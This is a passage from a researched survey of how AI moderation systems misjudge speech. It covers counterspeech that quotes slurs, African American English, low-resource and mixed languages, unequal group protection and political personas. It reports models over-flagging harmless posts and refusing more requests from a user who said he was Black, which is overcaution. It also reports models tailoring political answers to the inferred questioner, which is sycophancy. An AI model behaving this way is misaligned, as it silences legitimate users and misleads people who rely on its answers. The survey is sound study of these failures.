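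Reclaimed slurs can't always be judged from the text alone. The same words may be friendly from a member of the group and hostile from an outsider, and a short post often doesn't show who is speaking. Davidson and colleagues accept that a platform should not penalise African Americans for saying the n-word to one another. They also ask, but don't answer, what it should do when a White user says it to a Black user, and whether the relationship between the two ought to matter.

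### Quoting abuse in order to answer it

The woman who quoted a slur from the town meeting was reporting that somebody had said it to her, not reclaiming the word. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. People who report abuse or reply to it often have to mention the words they object to.

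One campaigner interviewed by Röttger and colleagues had seen moderation systems flag people for quoting someone to call that person out. The last column of the table gives the results for such posts. Perspective flagged 84.4% of denunciations that quoted a hateful statement. It also wrongly flagged 96% of negated statements, for example that no member of a named group deserves to die. SiftNinja did well here mainly because it flagged little except slurs.

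Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with LLMs in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. Counterspeech is speech that answers hate or falsehood. The test used real hateful or misleading statements paired with replies by experts, social media users and recruited volunteers. One reply begins, "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". On average, a reply shared a run of about three and a half words with the statement it answered, so a system that judges by wording is judging some of the same words in both.

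GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, labelled 8.9% of the replies to hate as hate speech and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. In a separate task, it had to judge whether each text used harmful language or only mentioned it. It wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misjudged in that task, compared with 4.5% of those it had judged correctly. This fits the idea that confusing mention with use causes the false flags, although some replies may have been harder to judge in both tasks.

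GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 12% of replies defending Jewish people and 9% of those defending people of colour, but only 1% of those defending women. Quotation marks seemed to increase the errors, even though they should make it clearer that a writer is mentioning words rather than using them. GPT-4 flagged 29% of replies to hate that contained quotation marks and 7% of those without them. The 29% figure is based on only seven replies, but the same pattern appeared in the larger set of replies to misinformation, at 25% against 10%. One likely reason is that people put quotation marks around the harshest language to distance themselves from it.

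Gligorić and colleagues point out that testimony about one's own experience, journalism and legal disclosures also depend on mentioning harmful words. They measured error rates only for counterspeech, so the rate for a post like the woman's could be higher or lower.

### Have LLMs fixed this?

Large language models have reduced some of this wrongful flagging. On the same replies to hate, Perspective's toxicity score produced false flags 20% of the time, more than twice GPT-4's rate. GPT-4 also caught more of the real hate, 80% against 63%. When Gligorić and colleagues used a prompt that explained the difference between use and mention, with examples and an instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4's false flags fell to 1.6% and it still caught 78% of the real hate. Older classifiers don't take prompts, so they can't be given such an explanation. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer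 models may well do better without one.

USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) describes work by two of the university's doctoral students, Dorn and Kezar, who found that LLMs routinely mislabelled queer and non-binary people's speech as harmful, particularly when it contained reclaimed slurs.

More recently, Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, from a plain keyword list to two current guard models, in 11 languages. They measured how reliably each system ranked harmful messages above harmless ones that looked similar, and compared the result with the accuracy of individual native speakers on the same cases. The systems did worse than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. This was despite a comparison that favoured the systems, since a ranking doesn't depend on where an operator sets the threshold, while the human annotators had to give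 a plain yes or no. More capable systems separated the two kinds of message better in nine of the languages, but a current guard model can still judge a message by its form rather than its purpose.

Dialect bias is harder to judge because recent tests don't always use recent kinds of model. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in Standard American English through toxic-bert, an older classifier built on BERT and trained on comments released by Jigsaw. On average, it scored the AAE tweets as 1.8 times as toxic and gave them 8.8 times the score for "identity hate". Ghimire reports that AAE had the higher false positive rate at every threshold between the extremes. But the calculation treats all 20,000 tweets as harmless, as Ghimire acknowledges, so this is another raw flag rate. The benchmark shows that a widely available classifier still has the old pattern,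 but not whether an LLM reading a platform's policy does too.

An LLM may treat AAE differently from a classifier trained on 25,000 tweets, though not necessarily more fairly. It was trained on far more AAE, and may recognise "his ass" as an ordinary way of saying "him". But the experiments by Hofmann and colleagues, described in the previous section, found that LLMs attributed worse traits to writers of AAE even when nobody mentioned race. In those experiments the LLMs judged the writer, which is a different task from moderating the writer's post.

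Including an author's profile and earlier posts in the prompt could help an LLM recognise a reclaimed slur, much as knowing a tweet's dialect led the 2019 crowdworkers to judge it less harshly. But this information could also make the model stricter. Haq and Saldías found that two open chat models refused more requests when a user said he was Black.

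## Which languages are served worst?

African American English is at least a variety of English, the language that models handle best. A system that misclassifies posts in other languages may remove harmless ones and leave up abuse aimed at the people who speak those languages. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) cites documented cases of both errors in the Global South, where some regions have had no moderation and others have had keyword filters that censor words out of context.

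Failing to catch abuse can have serious consequences. As Sabadin and colleagues recount, an assessment commissioned by Facebook concluded that the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that Meta's systems had also failed to detect and deal with content targeting Tigrayans during the conflict in northern Ethiopia.

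### Why a model misreads a language

The simplest reason some languages are served badly is a shortage of text, which is extreme for languages such as Chichewa. Labelled examples of harmful posts are scarcer still, so developers often machine-translate English ones. According to Sabadin and colleagues, developers now claim that their guard models cover 17 languages (PolyGuard) and 119 (Qwen3Guard), but the training data relies substantially on such translations.

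Examples translated from English show a model what English speakers find abusive, but not which words are insults in another language or how their meanings vary by region. When Muhammad and colleagues searched Twitter for hateful Hausa keywords, most of the tweets they found were harmless, because the same word can mean different things in different parts of Nigeria. *Aboki* means "friend" in the north but can be an insult in the south.

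A language's name can also hide large differences between its dialects. *Detecting Hope, Hate, and Emotion in Arabic Textual Speech and Multi-modal Memes* (2025) reports around 380 million Arabic speakers across six major regional dialect groups, and argues that a classifier needs training on all six. In *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 24,051 prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties, and found large performance gaps between the better-resourced varieties and those of the Maghreb. Naming the dialect in the prompt did not help. Performance improved only when the researchers built dialect information into the model's internal representation of the text.

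Many bilingual people mix their languages. A Hindi speaker asking how to get a loan might type "Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?", a Hindi sentence with an English noun, written in Latin letters. It can be difficult even to identify the language of such a post. Muhammad and colleagues had to build their own identification tool because existing ones often failed on African social media posts that mixed languages or used more than one script. A platform that sends each post to a model for its language would have the same problem.

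*Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on seven tasks in Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil, each mixed with English and typed in Latin letters. Average accuracy fell from 68.7% in English to 61.2% in the most heavily mixed text for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and from 61.4% to 54.1% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Detecting toxicity was one of the two hardest tasks, and most models scored below 50% on it. These figures need some caution because software produced the mixed sentences, and the published results give three different models identical scores to the decimal place, which looks like a copying error.

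### Can a system tell hate from its look-alikes?

The October 2026 study by Sabadin and colleagues is the most careful comparison between languages. Sabadin and Harding work for Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and the third author, Kingston, is a senior adviser there. All three therefore have an interest in persuading the field that current methods fail. They tested no commercial system, including Tuteliq's, and released their code and the result for every test case.

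The five open systems were a keyword list, a toxicity classifier, a small and a larger version of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard. The test sentences came from HateCheck and its multilingual successor, which native speakers wrote or checked. For each of the 11 languages there were about 140 hateful statements with no slur, swear word or explicit insult. There were also roughly 900 harmless sentences that looked like hate, such as replies that quoted it in order to condemn it. (The slower guard models scored only a sample of these in most languages.)

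A system that understands the language should give the hateful statements higher scores. The researchers' measure, known as AUC, takes one hateful and one harmless sentence at random and asks how often the hateful one scores higher, counting a tie as half:

AUC = P(hateful scores higher) + ½ P(tie).

A perfect system gets 1 and a coin toss gets 0.5.

Native speakers had given only yes-or-no verdicts, but the same formula works for them. Suppose a speaker flags a share h of the hateful sentences and passes a share k of the harmless ones. The speaker gets both sentences of a random pair right with probability hk, and gives both the same verdict, a tie, with probability h(1 − k) + (1 − h)k. The total is

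hk + ½[h(1 − k) + (1 − h)k] = (h + k)/2,

which is simply the average of the speaker's two success rates. People and systems can then go on one scale.

Individual native speakers scored between 0.70 and 0.99, depending on the language. The keyword list and the classifier stayed close to chance in every language. The small Qwen3Guard averaged 0.65 in nine of the languages, while the larger Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard both averaged 0.81. These stronger models were better on average, but their performance was also more uneven across languages. In Arabic, they raised the score only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi typed in Latin letters all three guard models scored 0.54. Native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi, so the sentences were readable enough.

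In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, and they are weak evidence that the systems perform well. The French annotators labelled 55% of the harmless texts that resembled hate speech as hateful, so the standard for comparison was unusually low.

### How the worst-read language can look fairly treated

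The table shows how often the two larger guard models made errors in five of the languages. For each model, the first figure is the false positive rate on the look-alikes, which are much harder to classify than ordinary posts, and the second is the miss rate on the hateful statements.

| Language | Larger Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Larger Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
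|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both models missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language. Their false positive rates were also lowest in Hindi, but only because they flagged fewer sentences of any kind, hateful or harmless. The keyword list flagged no Hindi sentences at all, because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the script in which Hindi is normally printed, and the test sentences were in Latin letters. Its false positive rate was therefore 0% and its miss rate 100%. A platform that relied on such a system might mistake the absence of flags for an absence of hate in Hindi.

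In Arabic, one of the 17 languages it was built for, PolyGuard flagged 69.0% of the harmless sentences that resemble hate and missed 15.9% of the hateful ones. Its ranking score of 0.59 means that it barely separates the two kinds of sentence, so no threshold could fix both failures.

### How much of the gap is luck?

Sabadin and colleagues want evaluators to report the gap between the best- and worst-served languages as a headline figure. However, chance alone produces such a gap, even when a system serves every language equally well. If a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and a tester used 100 sentences per language, the best and worst results would differ by 9.2 percentage points on average. With 400 sentences per language, the average difference would still be 4.6 points.

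To address this, they shuffle the results among the languages thousands of times, keeping the number of sentences per language fixed, and see how large a gap the shuffling produces. They shuffle whole sentence templates because sentences built from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. The larger Qwen3Guard's protection differs between languages by more than chance would explain. The gap in missed hate between Hindi and English was 68.6 points, against 23.5 expected by chance. With Hindi excluded, the gap between Arabic and English was still 54.9 points, against 20.1.

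The difference in over-flagging is much less certain. PolyGuard's false positive rates spanned 12.3 points across the languages, and chance alone would produce a spread of about 12.6. The statistics show that PolyGuard over-flags heavily in every language and gives Arabic speakers less protection, but not that it over-flags Arabic more than, say, German, although the researchers describe Arabic as the language it silences most.

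The study also has limits that matter for real moderation. All three guard models were designed to judge chatbot requests, but the researchers tested them on short, artificial statements. None of the 11 languages is low-resource, meaning short of digital text or labelled data, so the gaps could well be wider for smaller languages.

### Languages with far less data

Muhammad and colleagues built AfriHate by having native speakers label tweets in 15 African languages as hateful, abusive or neutral. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, averaged an F1 score of about 62 out of 100 when given only definitions of the three labels. It did best in Yorùbá, at 75, and worst in Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, at 46. Adding 20 labelled examples to the prompt raised the average to about 71.

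A smaller model of an older type, pre-trained on African languages and then trained on all the AfriHate labels, did better still, averaging 78. It also scored 78 in Tigrinya, so GPT-4o's poor result there doesn't mean the language is unusually hard to moderate. But the smaller model needed enough examples to learn from. The Yorùbá data contained only 150 hateful tweets, and the smaller model scored 12 on the hate category, while GPT-4o scored 53. For a language in which nobody has collected much hate speech, a general LLM may be the better choice.

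*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted HateCheck's sentence templates to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and kept 13,579 sentences on which three native speakers agreed unanimously. Without extra training, OpenAI's o3 did best of the 12 models, with F1 scores of 89 in Indonesian, 88 in Vietnamese, 83 in Tagalog and 80 in Thai. Most of the open models did worst in Tagalog, several scoring below 60. The models had little trouble with direct threats and slurs, and did worst on replies that quote or refer to hate in order to condemn it. GPT-4 showed the same confusion of use and mention in English. The test has no mixed-language sentences, although the researchers note that people in the region often mix languages to evade moderation.

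*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compared guard models with general LLMs in ten African languages. It used safe and unsafe requests to chatbots, so it bears on moderation only indirectly. Guard models did worse than the general LLMs, and nearly half of them had F1 scores of about 53 or lower at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. The models that were better at spotting unsafe requests often had larger drops in performance outside English, much as the larger guard models had a bigger lead in English than in Arabic. The African-language prompts were machine translations from English that native speakers checked and corrected, so performance on naturally written requests could differ.

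The same request can also get a different verdict in a neighbouring language. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) gave ten leading LLMs the same prompts translated into 12 South Asian languages and found that the safety verdicts agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. Some models refused harmless requests in low-resource scripts, and others let unsafe answers through. The 12.8% may make the models seem less consistent than they are. If it counts only prompts that got the same verdict in all 12 languages, a model that gave its usual verdict 84% of the time in each language, independently, would score about the same (0.84¹² ≈ 0.12).

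Real posts are harder to classify than test sentences because so few of them are hateful. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from a single day in 2022, and judged 0.29% of them hateful on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, since superseded, caught much of the hate, but only by wrongly flagging a great many other tweets. The systems tested performed particularly poorly in the non-European languages. They also did worse in English than in several other European languages, so abundant training text does not guarantee good results.

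Older classifiers were still useful for deciding which tweets human moderators should read first. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. In a simulation where moderators started with the highest-scoring tweets, roughly 1,000 moderators could prevent most engagement with hateful tweets in German. A comparable result in Arabic required at least ten times as many moderators, partly because there were more tweets to check and partly because the classifier ranked them less well.

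### Coverage and accuracy

The best argument for using LLMs in these languages is that they had so few moderators and classifiers before. Facebook had two people reviewing posts in Sinhala when anti-Muslim violence broke out in Sri Lanka in 2018, according to *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an article by APC, a civil-society network that opposes Meta's shift to AI moderation. Tonneau and colleagues looked for publicly available hate-speech classifiers for Kenya and found none. An LLM can at least try to classify posts in a language for which no one has built a classifier, and o3's results in Southeast Asia show that it can do this well.

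Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company's newer systems can follow regional slang and code words, and that they expand coverage from about 80 languages to those spoken by 98% of people online. It gives early results for scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, but no accuracy figure for any language.

Here, a system covers a language if it accepts posts in that language and returns verdicts on them, as PolyGuard does for Arabic and Hindi. The 98% is also a share of people, many of whom speak more than one language, so someone who posts in English and Twi could count as covered because of English alone.

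Meta says it switches to AI-first enforcement only where the new system has consistently beaten the existing one in all its tests. This condition is demanding in English, but in a language with two reviewers, a system could meet it and still miss most of the abuse. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about 200 sentences per language to reliably detect a language with a 20% error rate when the others have a rate of 10%, and about 800 to detect one with a 15% rate. The tester needs that many harmless sentences to compare false positive rates, and as many harmful ones to compare miss rates.

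## Do models protect some groups and political camps more than others?

A model may protect some people better than others, even when the posts about them are worded the same way. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, measured this with hateful sentences in which only the target changed.

### One insult, 125 targets

The test sentences had up to four parts: the word "all" or "some", one of 125 group names, a hostile phrase, and sometimes an ending that called for exclusion or harm. The groups ranged from Christians to animal rights activists and anti-vaxxers, and some of the names were slurs. Each group appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences. Friendly and neutral sentences, added to check for false alarms, brought the total to more than 1.3 million.

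Seven systems gave each sentence a score between 0 and 1: Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and four general LLMs (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). The researchers gave the LLMs no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see how the models themselves understood it.

Hateful sentences scored an average of 0.822 across all seven systems when they named a sexual orientation, 0.786 for race, 0.769 for gender and 0.737 for religion. The averages were much lower for social class (0.576), ideology (0.557) and interest groups (0.500). This ranking partly resembles platforms' rules, which often protect the groups with high scores and leave out people defined by their opinions or hobbies. Slurs among the names for race and sexual orientation probably also raised the averages for those two categories.

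The systems disagreed most visibly about particular targets. Six of them compare as follows.

| System | Average score, attacks on "woke people" | Average score, attacks on Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

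Mistral's service gave attacks on "woke people" a score of 0.943 and OpenAI's gave them 0.417, but this doesn't mean Mistral's would remove twice as many, because the two services flag sentences at different scores. Fasching and Lelkes worked out that OpenAI's flags a sentence at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63, so a sentence scoring 0.5 on both would be flagged only by OpenAI's. The general LLMs had no single cut-off. Mistral Large, for example, tended to switch to "hate speech" at a score of around 0.4 for Christians but around 0.5 for Asians.

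Comparing the two targets within one system is safer. All six systems scored attacks on Christians higher than the same attacks on "woke people". A simple left-wing tilt would produce the opposite, but the difference may arise because most hate-speech rules protect religion but not being "woke".

The systems also disagreed about positive statements. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to those about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03 or less. Praise for the Klan does not directly attack anyone, but many platforms would want to remove it. Some of the variation between systems may therefore come from what their developers designed them to detect.

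The sentences were artificial and in English, and they lacked the hints and slang of real abuse. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences containing slurs. The LLMs date from 2024. Jigsaw is keeping Perspective running until its shutdown, but offers users no direct help moving to a replacement.

### Newer models and hatred of women

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (September 2026), Wang and Song ran a similar test on four newer models, all from Chinese developers. They took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck and filled each one with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The models gave yes-or-no verdicts, which avoids the problem of scores that can't be compared. All four had an average success rate of at least 95% across hateful and harmless sentences.

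To isolate the effect of the group's name, Wang and Song calculated an "excess error" for each group g:

Δ_g = average over templates of (e_g − average of e for the other six groups),

where e is 1 if the model gets that version of the sentence wrong and 0 if it gets it right. On hateful sentences, a positive value means that the model misses hatred of group g more often than identically worded hatred of the others.

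For women, the excess was 8.3 percentage points in Hy4 Preview, 4.4 in DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 in GLM-5.3-Flash. The fourth model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, missed only two of the hateful statements about women. HateCheck found the same weakness years earlier in classifiers built on BERT.

The models' written reasons suggest what goes wrong. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but called the same sentence hate speech against a group when "trans people" replaced "women". This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hatred of women. Whether or not these reasons drove the verdicts, a human moderator reading them would see two standards.

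Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, yet the excess for women fell only to 6.7 points in Hy4 and 2.6 in DeepSeek, and chance could explain either drop. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 passed 13 statements that it had previously caught, on the grounds that immigrants were not on the list. The excess for women looks like inherited bias, since it persists despite a clear instruction. The increase for immigrants is bias by design, because it resulted from leaving immigration status out of the prompt's definition.

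Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, also found that models protect women poorly. They tested eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families on hate speech against ten groups, and measured how well each model ranked hateful posts above harmless ones. The average AUC was 0.69 for posts about LGBTQ+ people and 0.67 for Christians, but 0.59 for both Muslims and White people, 0.58 for Black people and 0.57 for women. This order doesn't follow the usual political lines, but the posts were not matched across groups, so those about some groups may have been harder to classify.

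### Do models lean left by default?

Complaints about political bias often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that a model leans to one side by default, that a persona prompt can shift that leaning, and that the default leaning changes which posts the model flags.

Plenty of evidence suggests that models have a default political leaning. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' predicted votes with real parliamentary votes and found the models left-leaning or centrist, and biased against right-wing conservative parties. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six leading models three sets of political questions, and all six leaned left on every set. On the 293 survey questions that divided Americans most sharply by party, the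 models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers 75% to 82% of the time.

The same experiment shows how easily that leaning changes. Törnberg and Schimmel repeated 500 of the more partisan questions, adding one sentence in which the person asking said they were a conservative Republican. The share of answers closer to Democrats' fell from 70–77% to 14–43%, depending on the model. When the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose to 85–93%.

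One explanation is that models give the answer the questioner seems to want. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time, even when the prompt did not describe the person. Most identified the likely questioner as a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the left-wing default is real, but conclude that it reflects how models respond to a certain kind of questioner and doesn't predict their answers to everyone else.

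A model's test result also depends on how the questions are presented. Debevc and colleagues gave each model the 62-item Political Compass Test in 300 combinations of language, instructions and answer format. The larger models usually came out as left-wing and libertarian, but their exact position varied with the format. The smallest models landed near the centre, mostly because their answers had little to do with the questions. Random answers average out to the centre, so a model can look moderate even if it can't interpret the questions.

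### Giving the moderator a political persona

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues at the University of Queensland tested how language models moderate content when playing a character. They started with 200,000 descriptions of invented characters, such as teachers, musicians and activists. Six open models took the Political Compass Test as each character, and the researchers selected 400 characters per model from the political extremes. The models then played these characters while judging 10,000 text posts or 458 memes.

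Having the models play political characters barely changed their accuracy in most cases. The three text models started between 77% and 81% and each gained about one percentage point or less. Among the models that read images, the smaller Qwen model was an exception, dropping from 64% to 57%. But models flagged posts more readily when playing some characters than others. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, labelled 36.7% of texts as hate speech when playing left-wing libertarians and 31.5% when playing right-wing authoritarians.

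Partisan differences were clearer in a separate set of 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups. The dataset's creators had labelled all of these posts hateful. The table gives the percentage that the two larger text models flagged.

| Group under attack | Llama 70B, left persona | Llama 70B, right persona | Qwen 32B, left persona | Qwen 32B, right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% | 54.0% | 37.3% |
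| Communists | 68.8% | 55.0% | 51.1% | 39.0% |
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% | 49.8% | 44.4% |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% | 48.4% | 35.1% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% | 44.1% | 50.4% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% | 45.1% | 51.4% |
| Conservatives | 53.9% | 61.6% | 43.4% | 50.9% |

In both models, personas on each side were stricter about attacks on their own camp. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest text model, left-wing personas instead flagged more posts whichever side was under attack, as if the persona had only lowered the threshold for flagging.

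Every post in this set was labelled hateful, so a higher percentage flagged means fewer misses. When Llama 70B played a right-wing character, it missed 49% of the attacks on liberals but 32% of those on Republicans. Because the set contains no harmless posts, the results don't show whether the characters also flagged fair criticism of their own side. Civelli and colleagues also give no results for these posts without a persona, so it is unclear whether either model favours one camp by default.

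Gianluca Demartini, the professor who led the study, said in the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) that it showed an underlying risk of LLMs leaning towards certain perspectives when they judge hateful content. The experiment supports this for models given an extreme persona. An operator who writes such a persona into a prompt creates bias by design, though the model must have learned from its training how a partisan would judge the post.

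### Some models resist a persona

Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, compared models with heavy safety tuning, which teaches a model to avoid harmful answers, with models that had very little. The heavily tuned models detected hate speech more accurately (69.0% against 64.1%), and political personas influenced them less. An earlier version of the paper (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2025) reported 78.7% for the heavily tuned models, so the gap shrank from 14.6 points to 4.9 in the revision. They now caution that they compared the models as people actually use them, so safety tuning alone may not explain the difference.

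A moderation model that resists steering is harder for an operator to make partisan, but any leaning it already has is also harder to correct with instructions. The 2025 version described safety tuning as a "strong ideological anchor". Some models resist because they are strict with everybody. In *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025), a small Gemma model played four different political characters judging political tweets in three languages, and was strongly biased towards calling the tweets offensive throughout. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that demographic personas did little to steer the three models tested, which flagged too much with or without them.

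Debevc and colleagues appear to contradict the Queensland result. They found that political personas could move a model most of the way across the political compass but had only a modest effect on the probability that models gave to "hate". On an economic scale from −10 to 10, one Gemma model scored −2.7 with no persona, −7.4 as a Marxist and 6.9 as a supporter of laissez-faire.

The two results are compatible because Debevc and colleagues averaged that probability over posts about all ten groups, none of which was a political camp. If a persona made a model stricter about attacks on some groups and more lenient about others, much of the change would cancel out in the average. There is therefore good evidence that personas can change the verdicts of some larger models, but the size of the effect depends on the model, the persona and the target.

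### Does the default leaning reach the verdicts?

This claim matters most for moderation as platforms normally run it, without giving the model a persona, but it has the weakest support. Feng and colleagues' experiment with partisan training text showed that a political leaning can change a model's verdicts, but not how strongly it does so in a current LLM.

Debevc and colleagues measured the political position and the hate-speech errors of the same eight models, but left the correlation between the two for a later version of their paper. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret with so few models, because the larger ones both lean further left and detect hate better.

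There is some indirect evidence that a model's political leaning need not distort its judgements. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) used GPT-4o to rate the partisanship of news broadcasts, then repeated the ratings with four other models, including xAI's Grok. The models differed in political orientation but agreed with human raters about equally well, and the study's main findings held for all of them. This result may not extend to moderation, however, because a small shift in a moderation score can decide whether a borderline post stays up, whereas a broad trend across many programmes can survive small shifts in the ratings.

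A direct test would give models with different political leanings the same attacks on Democrats and Republicans, along with harmless criticism of both, without assigning the models a persona. To show that the leaning caused any difference, researchers would also need to change one model's leaning and keep everything else the same, as Feng and colleagues did.

### Does moderation favour the left, or those in power?

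People who think moderation favours the left can point to the models' default answers. According to Törnberg and Schimmel, many people take those answers as proof that developers have built in their own politics. A stronger argument is that hate-speech policies usually protect people based on their identity but not their political beliefs, so a policy may forbid an insult to immigrants and allow the same insult to conservatives. A model that applied such a policy perfectly would restrict one side of an argument about immigration more than the other.

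Hate speech can be hard to tell apart from political commentary. HateCheck labels the sentence "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" as hateful. Hy4 passed it as legitimate political commentary, which Wang and Song count as a miss. A supporter of tighter immigration might agree with Hy4, while an immigrant who wanted to stand for office would have good reason to agree with the label. A researcher has to take a position on that dispute before deciding whether Hy4 made an error.

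Defenders of such policies reply that people can leave a party much more easily than they can change their ethnicity, and that the same rules protect Christians, men and White people. These are reasonable arguments, but adopting the policies is still a political choice rather than a neutral one.

The complaint that moderation favours those in power rests on different evidence. The errors already documented fall heavily on people with little influence over the systems: speakers of African American English, users of languages with very few reviewers, and minorities harmed in ways that annotators from the majority overlook. Critics also cite Meta's restrictions on political accounts.

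The persona and definition experiments raise a further concern because they show that small changes to a prompt can bias a model. Whoever controls the prompt can make some models more lenient about attacks on an opposing party while their overall accuracy hardly changes. In Hy4, leaving one group off a list weakened that group's protection. A government that can pressure a platform could therefore bias its moderation without retraining the model, and users could not see the change. None of these studies shows that a platform has done this, but an accuracy figure alone would not reveal it.

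The same model can be biased both towards the political left and against Black users. For example, it may give left-of-centre answers about taxation and still flag a Black user's harmless joke.

### Equal treatment and equal removal rates

A moderation system can meet either of two standards of political fairness that many people would accept, and still fail the other. The first is that it doesn't remove more posts by one party's supporters than by the other's. The second is that it gives the same verdict whenever two posts differ only in the party they name.

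Suppose 2% of posts by supporters of party A and 6% of posts by supporters of party B contain threats. A system that catches 80% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts, whoever writes them, will remove about 2.6% of A's posts and 5.7% of B's. To lower B's removal rate to A's without changing how it treats harmless posts, the system would have to catch only 27% of the threats by B's supporters. To raise A's rate to B's while still catching 80% of threats, it would have to flag 4.2% of A's harmless posts. In either case, two posts with the same wording would have different chances of removal because of their authors' politics.

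The figures would look just as unequal if the platform had defined threats by phrases that mostly B's supporters use. Finding that the model treats matched posts equally would not rule that out. Checking for it requires examining the rule and having people from both parties label a sample of the posts.

In Wang and Song's results for harmless sentences, the two standards lead to different conclusions about GLM. The model wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people, and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. When Wang and Song compared only templates shared by all seven groups, most of the difference disappeared. Eight of GLM's 13 false positives about Black people were reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. GLM was mostly reacting to the words rather than the group's name, so it did fairly well by the standard of contrast pairs,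 but a Black user who wrote those words to a friend would still have the post removed.

Political contrast pairs pose a further problem because swapping the parties can change more than the target. "Republicans are vermin" and "Democrats are vermin" make a fair comparison, but "Republicans voted against the bill" and "Democrats voted against the bill" don't if only one of them is true. A tester who swaps "conservatives" for "communists" also assumes that both groups deserve the same protection, which some voters on each side would dispute.

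## Do models miscount opinions when they label them?

A council that wants to know what residents think of closing a clinic could collect every post on the subject and have a model label each one as for, against or neutral. Counting the labels produces a figure such as "48% in favour". That figure is the share of posts, not residents, since one resident may write fifty posts. It also includes the model's labelling mistakes.

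Researchers already use LLM labels to measure opinion. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) used an LLM to label Reddit posts about the Israel-Gaza war by stance, then trained a smaller classifier on those labels. The LLM's labels matched a human's 87% of the time, but only one person checked them. The paper warns that any political bias in the LLM's labels could pass to the classifier and distort its results at scale. The 87% figure doesn't measure how far off the totals for each stance are, because that depends on which mistakes the LLM makes.

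### From labels to a percentage

Let p be the true share of posts in favour of the closure. The model labels some of these correctly, and that proportion is its true positive rate, or TPR. It also wrongly labels some of the remaining posts as in favour, and that proportion is its false positive rate, or FPR. The council therefore sees

measured share = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

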